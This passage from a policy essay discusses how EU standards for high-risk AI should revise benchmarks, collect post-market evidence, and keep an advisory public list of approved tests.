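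Scheduled updates would prevent a test from staying in use just because nobody had asked for a revision. Akhtar and colleagues recommend deciding at the design stage when to revise or retire a benchmark. Updates every six months, as proposed for classifying general-purpose models, would be too frequent for most high-risk systems, because a small company could hardly finish one assessment before the test changed. Reviewing the test yearly, and changing it only if there is evidence of a fault, would be more manageable. The laboratory would have to run the old and new tests on the same systems for a while, since 90% on one may be equivalent to 80% on the other.

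The review also needs evidence from real use. The EU adopted CO2 limits for cars in 2009 but required fuel meters in them only from 2021, so for 12 years it depended largely on outsiders to measure the gap between test results and emissions on the road. Providers of high-risk AI must already monitor their systems after sale. If they reported the results in a common format, an authority could see whether systems that pass a test also work well for the people who use them.

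A separate list of current tests would be the quickest to change. The standard would set out what a good test needs, and a public body would keep a list of tests that meet those conditions. The Joint Research Centre could do this work. Its *AI benchmarking* (2025) describes it as an important task for policymakers to help assess which benchmarks can be trusted.

The legal status of such a list would need as much care as that of a list for classifying models. If using a listed test earned the presumption of conformity, whoever kept the list could change the effect of a cited standard without a new citation. An advisory list would avoid this. Using a listed test would give a provider good evidence, and providers that chose a different test would have to explain why. If a test leaked, the list's keepers could remove it the same week and publish the reason, without any company losing a presumption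 it had relied on.
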